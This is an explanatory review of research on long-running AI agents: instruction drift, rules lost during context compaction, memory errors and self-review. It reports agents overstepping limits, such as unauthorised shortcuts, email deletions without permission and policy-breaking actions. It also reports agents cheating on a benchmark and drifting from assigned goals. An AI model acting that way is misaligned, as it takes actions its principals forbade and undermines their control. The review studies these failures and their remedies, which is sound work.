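The difficulty of a task can matter as much as the length of its context. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. Several of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions, but performance collapsed as the difficulty rose. This helps explain why scores vary so much between benchmarks. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for leading models, but OOLONG, a newer long-context test, as not yet saturated.

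*General Decision Models* (2026) tested GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and found that all three still used evidence in the middle of the context least, even in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On another benchmark, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, but the longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder.

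OpenAI says earlier models sometimes lost track of the original request when a user gave new directions mid-task, and that Astra handles this better, but it gives no figures. Laban and colleagues studied a similar problem.

### When the window is cleared

These experiments discard the context after scoring the answer, so they provide evidence mainly about *a* and little about the rates at which errors cause further errors (*b*) and get repaired (*r*). Laban and colleagues come closest to measuring *b*, because a wrong answer in their experiment could lead to further wrong answers, but only within one conversation.

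Degradation within a context window is often reversible. Mistral recovered much of its accuracy with a short new prompt, and GPT-4o did far better with the complete list in a new conversation than at the end of an old one. These results support resetting the context. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from its notes.

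Notes can also carry a mistake from a crowded context window into later sessions. Once the bookkeeping agent has saved a wrong conclusion, it starts the next session with that conclusion and may have no reason to open the bank statement again.

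## Controlled tests of whether instructions stay in force

Compaction is only one reason the bookkeeping agent might stop following the owner's rule about bank statements. The rule may still be in the context window but influence the model less than it did at first. Or the agent may have closed so many bills that it keeps closing them despite the rule.

The three causes look the same in the ledger. Anyone who can read the context window can spot a deleted rule. If the rule is still there, it is harder to tell whether it has lost influence or the agent is copying its own past actions. To separate these two causes, experimenters have to keep the length of the history fixed and vary the agent's actions in it. Most of the tests below measure either instruction adherence, the share of occasions on which an agent obeys an instruction that still applies, or the violation rate, the share on which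 it doesn't.

### When the rule is still in the window

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of whether chatbots keep following their instructions. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, which might for example require answers in French. At each round they asked one copy a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed its prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted from their prompts within eight rounds. LLaMA2 also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it knew only from that copy's replies. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, attention to the system prompt dropped each time the other speaker took a turn but stayed nearly flat while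 the model wrote its own reply. This suggests that length alone did not dilute attention, because attention would then have fallen steadily.

Those models are long out of date. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 later models in 4,416 trials. Each model had to investigate a software fault and, in the second turn, read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After some routine turns, the user asked for a detailed report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked it against each rule. Gamage usually ran 30 trials for each model and condition.

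| Rule | Model | Obeyed at turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use bullet points | Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Never use bullet points | Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use code blocks | Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use the word "however" | Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Always include the incident number | Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
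| Always end with "[AUDIT-OK]" | Qwen 3.5 | 47% | 40% | 33% |

The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models. The ban on bullet points lost force in two of them and wavered in a third, and the ban on code blocks lost force in one. Compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher throughout. One of the "always" rules failed in most of Qwen's reports.

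Still, there are two reasons to expect "never do X" to fade sooner than "always add Y". Gamage favors diluted attention as the explanation, which would hurt a prohibition more because the prohibition has to overcome a habit in every reply. The other explanation is that a model imitates its own earlier replies. A reply with an incident number gives the model an example to follow, while a reply without bullet points contains nothing to copy. Once a bullet point slips in, it becomes an example too. Gamage's design cannot separate the two explanations.

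The scoring also favours "always" rules. A report passes if the incident number appears once, but fails if it contains a single bullet point. A model with an independent 1% chance of using a bullet point on each line would write a 60-line report without one only about 55% of the time. Gamage did not adjust for report length.

In another condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 unused tools, about 10,000 tokens, to the context. This lowered Mistral's adherence to the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. Gamage also tested two models with neutral descriptions of similar length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the harm in one model and none in the other, so the content of the added text evidently matters as well as its length.

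### When compaction deletes the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent still follows a rule after its history is condensed into a summary. In each session, the agent received a rule, did a series of harmless tasks, and then got a request that would naturally lead it to break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. The agent had to respond with one tool call, and a program checked whether that call broke the rule.

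The test ran seven models through 1,323 sessions under several conditions. The models never broke the rule while it was in their context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of sessions. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. Results after compaction varied widely by model. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke it in 4% of sessions, compared with 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

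A language model then checked which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. Chen had deliberately interfered with some of these summaries, so an experiment on GLM-5.1 alone gives cleaner evidence. GLM obeyed the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

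Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the violation rates, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because its own summaries kept the rule. When given DeepSeek's summaries, it broke rules in half its runs. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. That is slightly overstated, because DeepSeek and Claude behaved very differently when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

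The kind of rule mattered even more. Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on outside email, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models learn those norms in training and tend to follow them without a reminder, but they don't learn a company's spending limit or the owner's rule about bank statements that way.

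Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated the effect of compacting an agent's history into a summary from the effect of omitting rules from that summary. Their agents, based on five models, did legitimate jobs in simulated workplaces, such as restoring a broken service, and always had a permitted way to finish. Partway through, an unauthorised shortcut became available. In four of the workplaces, agents took the shortcut in 0% of runs with the full history, 0% with a summary that kept the rules, and 87% with a summary that left them out. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

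The 87% figure shows what can happen once a rule is gone. It doesn't measure how often real summaries drop one, because the team built the omission into the test and chose workplaces where violations had been common. In an earlier part of the study, agents took the shortcut in 9% of runs even with every rule in view. Agents without the rules caused no violations when no shortcut was available, so a missing rule can go a long time without doing visible damage. For example, the bookkeeping agent could lose the rule about bank statements and still keep accurate books until the first time the bank schedules a payment but doesn't make it.

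### How often ordinary summaries drop rules

Chen's sessions were short, and the summaries were heavily compressed. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Deployed agents usually get more room for their summaries, but they also have far more history to summarize.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test. Agents had up to six hours to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no wrapping it in new code, and no internet access. The harness's ordinary summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per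 summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

The loss barely showed in the agents' scores. Overall, the two models with million-token windows did about equally well whether compaction came early or late. Their files recorded what they had built and what remained to do, so they could recover most of what a summary left out. But the rules had appeared only in the first message, not in these files. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they started.

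Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept the constraint in 81% of cases. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The team suggests that summaries favor information the model needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without instructions about what to leave alone.

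In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They placed a single instruction in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, many of them stitched together from unrelated chats, and the summaries kept it only 17% of the time on average. In conversations of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one of the datasets. Even when the instructions occurred naturally in software projects, no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of them. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models. The instructions in Salle and colleagues' real sessions were also part of the work at hand, rather than one stray sentence among hundreds of unrelated turns. Given these differences, a single retention rate for compaction would mean little.

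### Putting the rule back

In constraint pinning, Chen's remedy, the harness stores the rules separately, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are there. In Chen's tests, this used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It did not make agents overcautious. In trials with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the uncompacted history.

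Rules in the system message did not need this help because Chen's harness never compacted that message. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the user gave the same rules in conversation and by 45 points when the rules came from a memory entry. The bookkeeping agent's owner would do better to put the rule about bank statements in the standing instructions than to type it into the chat.

Pinning works only on rules that the harness can recognise and quote. A remark such as "Be careful with Halden, they're touchy about late payment" may never be stored. Wang and colleagues tried a separate step that searches the conversation for such constraints and appends them to the summary, and it kept over 90% of them. Chen adds that a model cannot reliably tell whether a later message cancelling a rule comes from the person in charge. A harness that pins rules will also keep inserting a rule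 that the owner has dropped until somebody removes it from the store.

A restored rule may also conflict with the summary it is added to. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to take no action until told to. The agent deleted nothing without permission in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with unauthorized deletions. The rate of unauthorized deletion in those 75 sessions was therefore 37%, close to Chen's 38%. Repeating the rule in the user's next message lowered the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting spam, which would conflict with the rule if it were added back.

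A program outside the model can enforce some rules without relying on the model to remember them. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) does this for rules that software can check against files or logs, and leaves matters of judgment in the prompt. For example, a payment tool could check the bank statement itself before letting the agent close a bill.

### When the agent follows its own example

An agent's earlier actions can also lead it to pursue a different goal, even when its instructions are still in its context. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated investment fund and the goal of reducing its portfolio's carbon emissions. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means of reducing emissions, and to return to the emissions goal once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 trading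 quarters. The team then checked for ten more quarters whether the agent bought stocks in lower-emission companies and sold the others.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

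To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the instruction explained little of it. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a line of gibberish. The more gibberish the history contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, which is consistent with agents imitating their own history. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

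Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. These kept to the goal of profit almost perfectly for 30 quarters, despite emails and news that urged them to put the environment first. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent that had already drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading tests. In one of them, most models named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks that the weaker agent had bought.

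Some of this drift may come from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently once the team stated in the prompt that the goal applied to existing holdings. Inherited drift was also much weaker when the agents ordered a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room. But a model's own history could also keep it from adopting a new goal. When the team rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old one. A firm that changes its agent's instructions, or moves the agent to a newer model, may want to start a fresh session.

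Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a rule in a file that the harness loaded into the system prompt. Comments in the code contained increasingly forceful arguments against the rule. In one setting, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same rule. Most of the drift was towards security and privacy. The rule that GPT-5 mini abandoned told it to skip a security check to save time, so some owners would have welcomed the change. The arguments against the rule and the agent's own violations both accumulated over the tasks, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the drift.

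### Whether the decline is gradual

The published curves show compliance declining gradually, but most are averages over many runs, and an average can decline smoothly even if every run changes in a single step. The gradual change implied by words like "decay" and "drift" may therefore not occur within individual runs.

Suppose an agent obeys a rule perfectly until compaction deletes it, and each compaction does so with probability *q*. The share of runs that still have the rule after *n* compactions is then $(1-q)^n$, just like the chance of *n* steps without an error. With *q* at 37%, the rate at which real summaries dropped instructions about what to leave alone, the share falls to 63%, 40%, 25%, 16% and 10% over five compactions. That looks like gradual decay, though no agent in the example ever half-obeys. (The real curve would probably flatten, because a rule that one summary has stated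 clearly is likelier to survive the next.)

The average number of missing rules can also rise with each compaction because the mix of models changes. In the data of Salle and colleagues, the average rises partly because later summaries are built on earlier ones. But at the lowest threshold they tested, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the later averages come mostly from models that were already dropping more than one rule in their first summary.

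The evidence is weaker for rules that remain in the context window. Gamage used separate trials for each turn, so the fall from 73% to 20% doesn't show a change within any one conversation. Saebo and colleagues scored each of ten runs as obeying or violating at each task, and ten sudden switches at different times would produce the same rise. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt, the agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely, but the unsold stocks show that agents can also follow a goal only in part.

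An owner who waits for a downward trend may therefore get no warning. It is safer to compare each new summary with a list of the rules.

The simulated runs lasted ten hours at most, and many lasted only a few dozen turns. When an agent runs for weeks, each new session reloads any rule saved in the standing instructions, but it also reloads the ledger, including any entries the agent made while the rule was missing. None of these experiments tested which a model follows when it reads the rule and those entries together.

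## Tests of what agents write into memory and later recall

A harness can reload an owner's rule word for word from a file, but most of an agent's memory consists of a model's accounts of what it read or heard, and any of these can be wrong. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memorization hallucination" for cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking.

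### From one mistake to an established fact

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a false memory can start. An assistant congratulates a user and wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph. The memory system then records Mark as one of the supportive friends, storing the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user and losing the correction.

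The error can then spread without any further mistake, as the false note about Halden did. If the agent later puts Mark on a guest list and the system extracts new memories from that session, the store gains a second entry that matches the first.

Memory can fail in several ways, and a single score for correct answers does not distinguish them. Suppose Halden Timber changes its payment terms from 30 days to 14. The bookkeeping agent might record a discount that nobody offered (invention), never store the terms (omission), give another timber supplier's terms (confusion), or keep giving 30 days (failure to update). An omission may prompt the agent to look the terms up, but the other three errors produce an answer that looks correct.

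A correct memory can also become wrong while the store is idle. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note about which file contains a piece of code becoming outdated after a programmer reorganises the project.

### Which stage fails most

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem, a benchmark that separately scores how agents write, update and use memories. They generated conversations for 20 fictional users, with about 1,500 turns per user, and marked 14,948 "memory points", such as a user's job or health. Of these, 3,122 were updates to earlier points and 2,648 were distractors, false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms.

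After each session, the test compared the system's new memory entries with the points it should have stored, and checked whether the system had replaced outdated entries. The test also included 3,467 questions, which GPT-4o answered using the 20 most relevant memories for each. GPT-4o also graded the answers.

| Memory system | Share of memory points stored | Share of stored entries that were accurate | Correct updates | Missed updates | Correct answers |
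|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 37% | 67% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47% | 52% | 55% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 74% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 82% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 94% | 35% |

Updating failed most often, nearly always because the system made no update. Wrong updates made up about 1% of cases or fewer. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to failures in extraction, since a system that never stored the old value has nothing to replace.

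Storing more can capture more true points, but it can also add distractors and inaccurate entries. MemOS captured more true points than any other system tested but also stored 55% of the distractors, while Memobase stored few of either. A longer version of the test added unrelated conversation until each user's history reached about a million tokens. The points worth remembering stayed the same, but the share Mem0 captured fell from 43% to 3%. The share Supermemory captured rose from 42% to 53%, but it also stored over three times as many entries, and the percentage of its entries that were accurate fell from 61% to 30%.

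The ranking deserves some caution because several people who worked on the benchmark also helped develop MemOS, the system that scored best. But even MemOS missed over a third of the updates.

### Claims that lose their source

A true statement in an agent's memory can mislead if the memory doesn't also record who made it or how sure they were. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran six memory systems through 56 short episodes in which a fact changed or somebody questioned it. Four of the six recalled a fact's previous value at least 89% of the time. The systems scored between 18% and 65% on questions about where a value came from or whether it was in dispute.

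Even a model with the complete conversations in view got only 66% of those questions right. Still, the team inspected the errors by hand and found that storage explained most of the differences between systems. In 20 of Mem0's 27 errors about sources, the retrieved memories did not include the source. The same was true of one in ten such errors by Cognee, another system.

Graphiti and LangMem had similar total scores, but Graphiti was better at recalling previous values (96% against 68%) and LangMem was better at recalling current ones (80% against 66%).

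Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, examined what happens to claims that the user never made. They wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle, comes from the user in one history and only from a document, a tool or the assistant in the other. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real memory systems.

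When the user had not made or endorsed the claim, the models left it out in 74% of cases, stored it with its proper qualification in 8%, and stored it as though it had the user's authority in 18%. About two thirds of the claims they stored had therefore lost their qualification. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, that proportion stayed about the same, but the models stored far more claims, so the share of all cases with an unqualified claim rose from 22% to 56%.

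The loss affected what agents did next. When memory held only the claim, models took the action it suggested in 50% of cases where the source didn't justify the action and in 49% of cases where it did. Stating the source in words lowered the rate of unjustified actions only to 41%, while a separate label for the claim's authority lowered it to 6%.

### Memory over 50 to 200 sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tests how memory changes over many sessions. Its benchmark, AgingBench, uses a program to generate conversations between a user and an assistant in six settings, such as software planning and personal scheduling. The main timelines have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, and some further experiments have 200 sessions. In the main timelines, all the facts that never change appear in the first eight sessions. The team asks about them at ten checkpoints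 between sessions 8 and 50, so a decline must come from what happens afterwards.

In one timeline, the user mentions a library membership number in passing, and later mentions an uncle's and a cousin's. The user keeps changing coworking spaces but never changes nutritionist, which allows a comparison between a fact that changes and one that stays the same. A program checks each answer against a key.

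Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of what they call aging.

| Mechanism | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting the memory drops a detail | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to 50 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | A value changes, but the agent gives another version | Share of changed values with this error at session 50 |
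| Maintenance | A change to the system itself, such as a new model, damages the memory | Extra share of stored facts lost, compared with a run without the change |

The team tested ten memory systems. Two search the raw history, three put the whole memory into the prompt, and five have a model turn the conversation into searchable entries. The rows below show how much the losses depended on the system and the model. For maintenance, a negative number means that changing the model reduced the loss of facts.

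| Memory system | Model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed notes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Self-managed notes | GPT-4o mini | 76% | 17% | 50% | −21% |
| Summary | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 24% | 35% | −5% |
| Consolidated memory | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |
| Consolidated memory | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 23% | 13% | −4% |
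| Search over raw history | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 29% | 56% | 0% |
| MemoryOS (searchable entries) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 22% | 81% | 0% |

When Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost almost none of the facts, while GPT-4o mini lost three quarters of them with the same design. Several models, including recent ones, lost most of the facts when they had to keep rewriting a memory of limited length. Systems that kept everything returned outdated information instead. MemoryOS lost no facts but gave an outdated version of 81% of the values that had changed.

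Zhu and colleagues conclude that no memory system does best on all four mechanisms. Their results support this, but only narrowly for Claude Haiku 5.5. With that model, self-managed notes had the smallest losses from interference and revision, and their loss from compression was within one point of the smallest.

Interference was hard to notice from the answers. When GPT-4o mini searched the raw history, it rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. This was partly because the prompt called for only a name or a number, which makes "I don't know" a less likely answer.

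Some questions were hard even with the full history in view. GPT-6 Luna could usually give the current value of something that had changed many times, but it almost never gave the correct number of versions. To count versions, an agent has to reconstruct the whole series of changes or keep a running tally.

### The limits of planted facts

AgingBench and HaluMem both set in advance what is worth remembering and plant it in the conversation, which makes exact scoring possible. To check that its questions were fair, AgingBench gave a strong model the whole history, and the model answered 99% of them correctly. But the planted material is mostly plain statements of simple facts, such as a membership number. A real bookkeeping agent has to notice that "scheduled, awaiting approval" does not mean "paid", and that the difference will matter later.

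In other ways the tests may be too hard. In one AgingBench timeline, the user changes coworking spaces 40 times in 200 sessions. Memory also has little advantage in the main timelines, because 122,000 tokens fit into many context windows. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the factual questions at session 50 when it read the full history.

The scripts are also fixed, so if an agent gives the wrong membership number in session 20, nobody acts on it and session 21 goes ahead as planned. A faulty rewrite of the memory can damage it for all later sessions, but a wrong answer cannot cause a wrong payment and then a wrong ledger entry. These benchmarks therefore measure how errors enter memory (*a* in the model above) much better than how existing errors cause new ones (*b*).

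### What a stronger model repairs

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent failed to write the fact down, failed to find it or failed to use it. To find out, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent works as usual. In the second, a perfect search returns every relevant entry from the agent's own memory. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversation. If the accuracies are $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, then

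$$\text{retrieval error} = P_2 - P_1, \qquad \text{writing error} = P_3 - P_2, \qquad \text{use error} = 1 - P_3.$$

Suppose an agent scores 60% under normal conditions, 75% with perfect search and 95% when given the original passages. Retrieval then accounts for 15 points of the loss, writing to memory for 20, and using the information for the remaining 5. Perfect search also returns competing entries, such as the uncle's number, so the model still has to choose between them. Comparing the three scores indicates where to look for a repair, but it doesn't prove a cause, since one stage can affect another.

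This division helps explain why a better model improves some results more than others. The table shows accuracy on factual questions at session 50.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Search over raw history | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Self-managed notes | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Consolidated memory | 7% | 2% | 8% |

When the full history is in the prompt, the model performs every stage itself, so a better model greatly improves the results. When the system searches the raw history instead, the index determines which passages the model receives, and a better model can't make up for the ones the index misses. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes problems only in the stages it performs.

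In the last row, however, stronger models did no better, even though the model writes the consolidated memory. The team observed that a memory with a tight length limit lost facts under every model tested. So a model that writes better memories helps only if the design gives it enough space.

### Replacing the model that maintains the memory

Companies regularly move their agents to newer models. AgingBench imitates this by having another model from the same family take over writing the memory at session 30. The original model continues to answer the questions, so any change in the answers must come from how the memory is written.

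When GPT-4o mini took over notes that GPT-6 Luna had kept, the notes lost 18% more of their early facts than they did without the change. When Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the notes retained 21% more. These are averages over 18 timelines, and the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points respectively.

Switching to a newer model can also make memory worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidated memory from Claude Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64% more of its early facts than in the comparison run. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost 30% of the facts by session 50, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had lost 88%. Memory quality evidently depends on how the particular model rewrites the memory, which cannot be predicted from its general ability. Replacing the model hardly affected systems that search stored entries.

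An upgrade could improve an agent's answers while its memory gets worse. Facts lost from memory can't be recovered unless somebody kept a copy of the old memory or the original records.

### Direct questions and real tasks

Most memory tests name the thing the agent should remember, as in "Who is my current nutritionist?" People more often ask for something that depends on a memory, such as an email to the nutritionist about a meal plan. Zhu and colleagues rewrote their questions as requests of this kind, and accuracy fell across the systems they tested. When the agents failed, they usually produced a complete-looking draft that left the name out, used a placeholder or named someone else. They asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of failures.

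In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most systems recalled a fact almost perfectly on request after 38 intervening sessions. When a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in only 0.8% to 12% of runs. One system could state that a user was allergic to tree nuts but still recommended macarons, which normally contain almonds. An owner who tests the bookkeeping agent by asking for Halden's terms could be misled, because the agent may answer correctly and then schedule a payment without looking the terms up.

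The task is harder still when the relevant fact has changed and nobody has said so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for a commuting plan, the agent should not suggest a cycling route. Across 400 such situations, the best of the tested models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55% of the questions correctly. Systems often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it.

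### Stored claims against fresh evidence

These results don't show whether agents give more weight to their own stored claims than to fresh evidence. A direct test would show an agent a claim it wrote in an earlier session and new evidence against it, then repeat the trial with the same claim attributed to someone else. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) is the closest study of conflicts between notes and evidence. The researchers gave small Qwen3 models a prompt containing a current calendar entry for Room B and an outdated note listing Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the note when it was plainly old, but followed it every time when they made it look current enough. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry produced most of the effect.

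The researchers call this over-trust, though it is often sensible to prefer the more recent of two records. The result matters for agents because copying a claim can give it a new date. In the Halden story, the bank's reply is from Monday, but the agent's note that the account is clear is from the following week. An agent that prefers the newer record would rely on the note. The test did not involve such copying, because the researchers wrote all the notes. The models also had no tools to check them.

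A related test, *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives models factual evidence that conflicts with users' remembered opinions and preferences. With the A-Mem memory system, Qwen3-8B had both the evidence and the conflicting memory available every time but answered correctly in only 26% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83% with the same system. Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" lowered its average score across all the benchmark's tasks by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system.

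A model can work out the right answer and then override it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's memory linked Tuesdays with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the answer to a new problem was 61 but doubled it and gave 122.

Only *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) used false notes that agents had written themselves. Some agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo stuck to a wrong description of their task even though every new attempt showed them the correct one. GPT-4o mini did not make this error.

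## Experiments on reflection and repeated rewriting of lessons

An agent can review its own work for mistakes and write down what to do differently next time. Developers hope this will raise the rate at which agents repair errors (*r* in the model above). But a review can also introduce errors into a correct record, and a lesson based on a mistaken record can cause further mistakes, which raises *b*.

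### Reflection with and without outside feedback

In Reflexion (2023), an influential early method, an agent that fails a task writes a comment on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. This improved results, but on a question-answering test the researchers used the correct answers to decide whether the agent should try again, so it did not have to discover its failures by itself.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

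| Model and test | First answer | Review that stops at the correct answer | Two rounds of review without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

A review process that stops once the answer is correct can never lower the score, because it never changes a correct answer. Without that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, some of the wrong options looked plausible, and asking the model to review its answer may have led it to choose them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

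### When a second look helps

Whether a review helps depends partly on how good the first answers were. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H,$$

which is positive only if *A* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 open models. When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its answers to yes-or-no questions about a text, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 5.4% of the right ones. At those rates, a review helps only if fewer than 87% of the first answers are right. Llama had started at 89%, so it lost about a point.

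Reviews lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 17% of its first answers were right. A bookkeeping agent whose entries are 99% correct has much less to gain. If a review repairs half of its wrong entries, the review does net harm once it spoils more than about one correct entry in 200.

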